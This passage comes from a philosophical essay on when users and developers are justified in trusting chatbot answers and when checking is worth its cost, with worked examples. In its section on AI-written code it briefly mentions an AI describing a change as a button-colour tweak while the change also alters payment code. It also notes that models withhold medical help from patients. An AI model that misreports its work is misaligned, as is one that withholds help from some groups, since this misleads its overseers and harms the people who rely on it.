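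Lackey also holds that an unjustified belief can defeat another belief. Suppose a user has checked her chatbot's dates for years and found nearly all of them correct, but a bad dream convinces her that it is always wrong about bridges. On Lackey's view, she is no longer justified in believing its answers about bridges. Graham and Lyons reply that the conflict only requires her to give up one of the beliefs, and that she should give up the one that came from the dream. That seems right, since a groundless belief should not cancel years of evidence.

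People also have evidence that they are not thinking about. Graham and Lyons imagine Chuck, who believes he has never owned a weapon but has forgotten that his parents gave him Chinese throwing stars in the 1980s. The forgotten evidence weakens his justification a lot if he would remember the gift after three seconds' thought, but only slightly if he would need long concentration and a few ninja films to remind him. Similarly, a user who once read about lawyers citing invented court cases has some reason for doubt even when she is not thinking of it, and more if she could easily recall it.

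On Graham and Lyons' theory, a person's justification depends on what she could work out from the mental states she is already in. They note that having an unopened encyclopedia nearby does not justify her in believing everything printed in it. By the same reasoning, an unread report on a chatbot's errors does not take away her justification for believing the chatbot's answers.

Sanford Goldberg is stricter. *Should have known* argues that a person who doesn't know something should have known it if other people legitimately expected her to be in a position that required knowing it. This can be true even if she couldn't have known it from her evidence, and even if she is not to blame. Some of these expectations come from a person's role. For example, a patient can expect a doctor to know about a dangerous side effect that medical journals reported last year.

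The developer has a role of this kind, because his customers can expect him to know roughly how often his service is wrong. In *The Normativity of Knowledge and the Scope and Sources of Defeat*, Goldberg considers people who seem well placed to know something but are not entitled to authorise others to believe it. He argues that the best explanation is that they have defeaters, sometimes including evidence they should have but lack. A developer who has never tested his model may be in this position. The bridge user, who only wants a date for a photo caption, has no such role. Her friends can expect her to take some care, but not to study test results.

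Even for the developer, it matters what the missing evidence would have shown. It would be odd to count a test as a defeater if it would have found that the model is right about 95 per cent of bridges, but Goldberg has a much better case if the figure would have been 40 per cent. If a user avoids the figures because she has grounds to suspect that they are bad, those grounds already give her a reason for doubt that someone who has never heard of the figures lacks.

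### Four people and one answer

Suppose a child, a first-time user, a regular user and a specialist ask the same chatbot when a little-known bridge opened, and all four believe its answer, 1931. The chatbot gives the correct opening date for 90 per cent of such bridges. Assume that this is the rate that matters to a reliabilist. Assume also that 1931 clearly seems right to all four once they read the reply, since otherwise phenomenal conservatism would not justify their beliefs.

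The child is six and has never heard that chatbots make mistakes. The first-time user has read the notice but knows nothing more. The regular user has checked 40 of the chatbot's answers and found four wrong. All four were among the eight answers that gave dates for old buildings. She does not know that the chatbot is worse on buildings than on bridges. The specialist has seen the test results for little-known bridges.

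| Is the belief justified? | Phenomenal conservatism | Reliabilism | Demand for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-time user | Yes, unless error seems a serious possibility | Yes | No |
| Regular user | No | No | No |
| Specialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The example of the child shows the appeal of phenomenal conservatism. Moretti points out that small children cannot reflect on their seemings and wonder what causes them, so the problem he raises does not affect them. People also ordinarily think that children have many justified beliefs, although they cannot understand questions about reliability. But a demand for evidence that applied only to chatbots would not take away the child's justified beliefs about her toys and her breakfast. Older children may also be able to understand the evidence. The questionnaire in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy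 AI Chatbots* (2026) includes a question about which prompts are most likely to reduce the risk of invented answers.

The first-time user's case depends on how she responds to the notice. If she wonders why 1931 seems right and cannot rule out that the chatbot invented it, Moretti would say she is no longer justified. McAllister would first ask whether invention is a serious possibility for her. Someone who demands evidence of reliability does not need to settle this, because the user had none even before she read the notice.

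All three views agree about the regular user because she has evidence that the chatbot is poor at questions like this one. Of the answers she checked, 90 per cent were right, but only half of the dates for old buildings were. Her evidence is misleading, but so was the false story Jones's parents told him about his memory, and Goldman thought that story took away his justification. If the four wrong answers had all been about song lyrics, she would have had little reason to doubt a date. Her record is useful because she checked right answers as well as wrong ones. If she had noticed only mistakes that looked odd, she would have missed a date that was wrong by three years and thought the chatbot better than it was.

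The specialist can be about 90 per cent confident that 1931 is correct, and her justification can rest on the test results whether or not the date seems right to her. If the results had shown that the chatbot was right about only 40 per cent of little-known bridges, her belief would be unjustified on all three views. If the child and the first-time user had relied on that same poor chatbot, a reliabilist would have to say that they were unjustified too, but a phenomenal conservative could still say that they were justified, because nothing would have seemed different to them.

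## When users and developers should check an answer

A specialist who is 90 per cent confident that the bridge opened in 1931 still has to decide whether to put the date in a photo caption, send it to a stonemason, or telephone the county archive first. She can't decide from her confidence alone, because the same chance of error matters more when a mistake would have worse consequences.

### Believing, acting and no longer checking

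Whether to believe an answer depends on the evidence, but whether to act on it also depends on what would happen if it were wrong. Adopting a policy of not checking also requires considering whether the source will stay accurate, because the policy covers future answers.

People can sensibly believe an answer without acting on it. The user may believe the answer 1931 and still not have it carved in stone until she has called the archive. People can also sensibly act on an answer they don't believe. A photographer who asks a chatbot where to find the timer on her camera may think the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. She tries it anyway, because a wrong answer would waste only a few seconds and she will see at once whether it worked.

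Some philosophers object to the first combination because they hold that anyone who may rationally believe something may also rely on it when deciding what to do. On their view, the user should believe only that the bridge *probably* opened in 1931. Others make an exception when the stakes are high. Either way, she should call the archive before the mason starts work.

The difference between belief and action also matters to phenomenal conservatives. Clayton Littlejohn worries that, on their view, the fanatic in Tooley's example might be morally justified in trying to kill unbelievers. Huemer replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some justification need not be "a sufficient degree of justification for taking action". By this reply, a stonemason may have enough justification to believe an answer but too little to act on it.

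A policy of not checking goes further still. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes unquestioning trust as a disposition to accept what a source says immediately, together with a disposition to brush aside questions about whether to accept it. Strong reasons can overcome this trust, but it withstands some weaker ones that would normally count against believing the source.

This kind of trust is more than reliance. After another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen depended on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could not stop questioning whether they would drive safely. He thinks people need unquestioning trust because their attention is limited. But such trust lets mistakes spread easily, since nobody examines what the source provides.

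Nguyen describes how novice climbers learn to trust a rope by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. Each fall tests the rope. A user who accepts a hundred dates from a chatbot without looking any of them up may grow just as comfortable with it, but she hasn't tested it. She could keep the convenience of accepting dates as she reads them and test the chatbot by looking up ten old ones every month. That would also give her a chance of noticing if an update had made the chatbot worse.

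### A rule for checking

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If the user acts without checking, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks first, and the check exposes any mistake in time, she loses only c. She should therefore check when

p × L > c.

Suppose 3 per cent of an AI's answers are wrong, a mistake would cost the user 1,000, and checking an answer costs 5. Her expected loss without a check is 30, so she should check. If a mistake would cost only 10, her expected loss is 0.30, and she should accept the answer. Checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about 167 (5 / 0.03).

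This calculation assumes that she knows the error rate for questions like hers and that the check catches every error. If it catches only a proportion d of them, she should check when p × d × L > c.

| Error rate | Loss from a mistake | Errors the check catches | Expected loss avoided | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | All | 30 | Yes |
| 3% | 10 | All | 0.30 | No |
| 3% | 1,000 | One in ten | 3 | No |
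| 0.1% | 1,000 | All | 1 | No |
| 33% | 10 | All | 3.30 | No |

A check that catches only one error in ten isn't worth 5, but the user still faces an expected loss of 30 if she puts the unchecked date on the stone. She should look for a better check or leave the date off.

Some checks miss most of the errors they are meant to catch. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses IatroBench, which tests whether models harm people by withholding medical help. An AI judge found no such harm in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful. Asking a second chatbot to confirm a date can also be a weak check, because the second may share the first one's mistakes.

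A user can often decide whether to check an answer without knowing the exact error rate. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, she can use the average, 5 per cent, for a single decision. With 1,000 at stake, she should check if the average is above 0.5 per cent (5 / 1,000). She has no good reason to think a chatbot's error rate on obscure bridges is below that, so she should check the date before the mason carves it, even if she has never seen a test result.

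### Whether a model is like a colleague

People who use models every day disagree about how much to check. Some treat a model's answer like the word of a slightly less reliable colleague. People don't look up everything a colleague tells them, and users can still learn a lot from an answer if they remember that it is only probably true. The checking rule supports this approach whenever a mistake would do little harm.

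Their opponents point out that a colleague who doesn't know something will usually admit it. An engineer who knows nothing about crop rotation in seventeenth-century Spain will say so, whereas a model may produce a plausible account. A model can also answer one question well and invent an answer to a very similar one, and a reader who isn't an expert can't tell the two kinds of question apart.

The second argument matters even if the model and the colleague make equally many mistakes. Suppose each gives 100 answers, of which three are wrong, and each mistake would cost the user $100. She can't tell which of the model's answers are doubtful, so her expected loss from accepting any one of them is $3. Checking an answer costs $5, so she checks none of them and loses $300. The colleague hesitated over ten of his answers, and all three mistakes are among those ten. Her expected loss on each of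 the ten is $30, so she checks them all and avoids every mistake for $50, a sixth of what she loses with the model.

Comparing a model to a colleague therefore works better when the model declines to answer instead of guessing, and current models differ greatly in how often they decline. The comparison works badly when a real colleague passes on a model's answer as his own, because the user will then judge the answer by the colleague's error rate instead of the model's.

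### What changes for developers

A developer may have good reason to check an answer that none of his customers should check. Suppose his service stores one answer about a bridge and shows it to everyone who asks. If a mistake would cost each reader $10 and the chance of error is 3 per cent, each reader's expected loss is $0.30, so no reader should pay $5 to check. But one check by the developer protects every reader. If he counts their losses as his own, the check is worthwhile once 17 people will read the answer (17 × $0.30 = $5.10). With 10,000 readers, it avoids an expected loss of $3,000.

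A shared source also makes mistakes harder to notice. If 10,000 people each asked a different neighbour, and 3 per cent of the neighbours were wrong, about 300 people would get the wrong date, and the others could correct them. If they all read the same stored answer, there is a 3 per cent chance that all 10,000 are wrong. The expected number of mistaken people is 300 in both cases, but if the stored answer is wrong, no other reader has the right date to correct it.

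When the model writes each reply afresh, the developer can't check one answer for everybody, so he has more reason to find out how often the model is wrong. Suppose he expects 10,000 replies on a subject, each mistake costs 1,000, and checking a reply costs 5. He thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. Without a test, he should have every reply checked, for a total of 50,000. If an accurate test showed that the rate was 0.1 per cent, he could stop checking and expect to lose only 10,000, saving 40,000. He has an even chance of getting that result, so the test is worth up to 20,000 to him. This gives him a practical reason to test the model, whether or not the lack of a test already defeats his justification for trusting it.

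He also decides what customers see. A link to the right page of the county archive might reduce a reader's cost of checking from 5 to 0.20. A reader with an expected loss of 0.30 should then check the date, which wasn't worthwhile before.

### Reliability for a particular person

The developer's test measures the model, but his customers' beliefs also depend on how they interpret its replies. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism, the theory Durán defends, pays too little attention to this. They use the example of KIARA, a project to build a rescue robot for exploring dangerous places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the limits of such software looks again. The same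 display can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person but not for another.

A police officer can't tell for herself whether the robot is reliable, so Schmidt and Blatt think she needs internal justification before she relies on it, meaning her own reasons to think that the process is reliable. For the robot's radiation map, these reasons have to take account of its limits. Its designers made it to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a contaminated laboratory.

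Schmidt and Blatt add that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. In their example, a man sees a long queue at his bank on Friday and goes home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, we may be happy to say that he knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may hesitate. The view that practical stakes can affect knowledge or justification in this way is called pragmatic encroachment, and many philosophers reject it. The checking rule supports the same advice without assuming this view. The chance that the bank has changed its hours is the same in both cases, but finding out is clearly worthwhile only when missing the deposit would be disastrous.

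Few people can assess a complicated system for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifying institutions to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main parts of the system, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and the precautions they have taken. The certifiers would also examine whether training had taught users the system's limits.

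With this division of labour, users still need a reason to trust the certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers work to recognised standards and that experts can criticise them openly, at least in liberal democracies. That is a better reason than the bridge user has for trusting her chatbot. But a certificate, like any other record, is worth less once the developer has updated the chatbot.

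### Two frameworks from 2026

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose standards for AI agents and the institutions around them. They want developers to show that an agent meets an agreed standard of competence in a field before deploying it widely. They also want agents to be honest about the limits of their knowledge and to make falsifiable claims, which means that an agent can give its evidence and state what would show its conclusion to be wrong. For example, a chatbot might support an opening date with a newspaper report from 1931 and add that a council minute recording an earlier opening would show the date to be wrong.

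A model's explanations can mislead, so Marchal and colleagues also propose outside support, including signed records of where content came from and "knowledge sanctuaries". These are collections of information that people have vetted and protected.

Karnatak and colleagues instead ask whether a particular person has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. They set three conditions for high-stakes work:

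- **Epistemic humility.** The system makes its limits clear in a way the user can act on, and continues to do so when she questions it.
- **Epistemic access.** She can inspect the basis of the output and challenge it.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not discount the knowledge or needs of some groups of people.

All three are necessary, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

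Their example of poor access comes from a study of three legal research tools, which gave invented or badly supported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but she may need much longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the claim. A citation therefore makes an answer quick to check only if the reader can easily compare the cited source with the claim.

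It is also hard to make refusals informative. AVA-AI, which answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports, at first had only about 50 of them and declined to answer 40 to 70 per cent of the time. Users took this as a sign that it couldn't do much. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10 per cent of the time, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

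The three conditions are too strict as a test of whether a belief is justified. Someone who has seen an AI do well on tests about little-known bridges can be justified in believing a date it gives for one, even if she can't inspect the source. Unfair treatment of other users doesn't by itself make the date less likely to be right, but it can affect which error rate applies. In IatroBench, models gave more complete guidance when a physician seemed to be asking than when a patient asked about the same case, so a test that used only physicians' questions would overestimate how much help patients get. The conditions make more sense as demands on developers, and Karnatak and colleagues use them to guide design.

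One of their proposals is "calibrated friction", which means slowing users down more when an output is riskier to rely on. They warn against basing the friction on the model's stated confidence, because asking careful users to recheck an unreliable signal won't help.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Suppose the developer uses an AI to write changes to his service's software, and three in 100 changes contain a serious bug. Some changes affect only the colours on a page, where a bug would cost 10. Others affect how the service charges customers' cards, where a bug would cost 1,000.

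The developer can run automated tests on each change for 0.10. If the tests catch 60 per cent of the bugs, they reduce the expected loss by 18 on a payment change and by 0.18 on a colour change. Both reductions exceed the cost of the tests, so he should run them on both kinds of change, but he doesn't need to check colour changes any further.

For payment changes, 1.2 bugs remain among about 98 changes that pass the tests, assuming that every sound change passes. The error rate is now about 1.2 per cent, and the expected loss is about 12 per change. If an engineer's review costs 5 per change and catches half of the remaining bugs, it avoids a loss of about 6, so it is worthwhile. A second engineer who catches half of the bugs the first one missed would avoid a loss of only about 3, which is less than the second review would cost.

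These figures depend on how good the checks are. The developer can estimate an engineer's catch rate by planting 20 known bugs among the changes and counting how many she finds. He should be more careful with tests that the AI wrote. If he asked it to allow refunds for 30 days and it took this to mean 30 working days, it may have made the same mistake in both the code and the tests, in which case the code will pass. Tests that somebody else writes from his original request are more likely to expose the mistake.

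He also has to know which changes are risky. A change that the AI describes as a new button colour might also alter the payment code. A simple program can list the files each change modifies and send any change that involves payments to an engineer. This form of calibrated friction doesn't depend on the AI's account of its own work.

The engineer may believe a change is correct before she reads it, since about 99 per cent of the changes that reach her are. She should still read it, because a bug would be expensive. If her policy were to approve payment changes unread, later code would build on any mistakes she let through, making them harder to correct.

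The developer's customers can't review the code. Someone about to enter her card number has to rely on checks by the developer or an outside auditor, and the only check she can make herself is the easy one of reading her bank statement afterwards.
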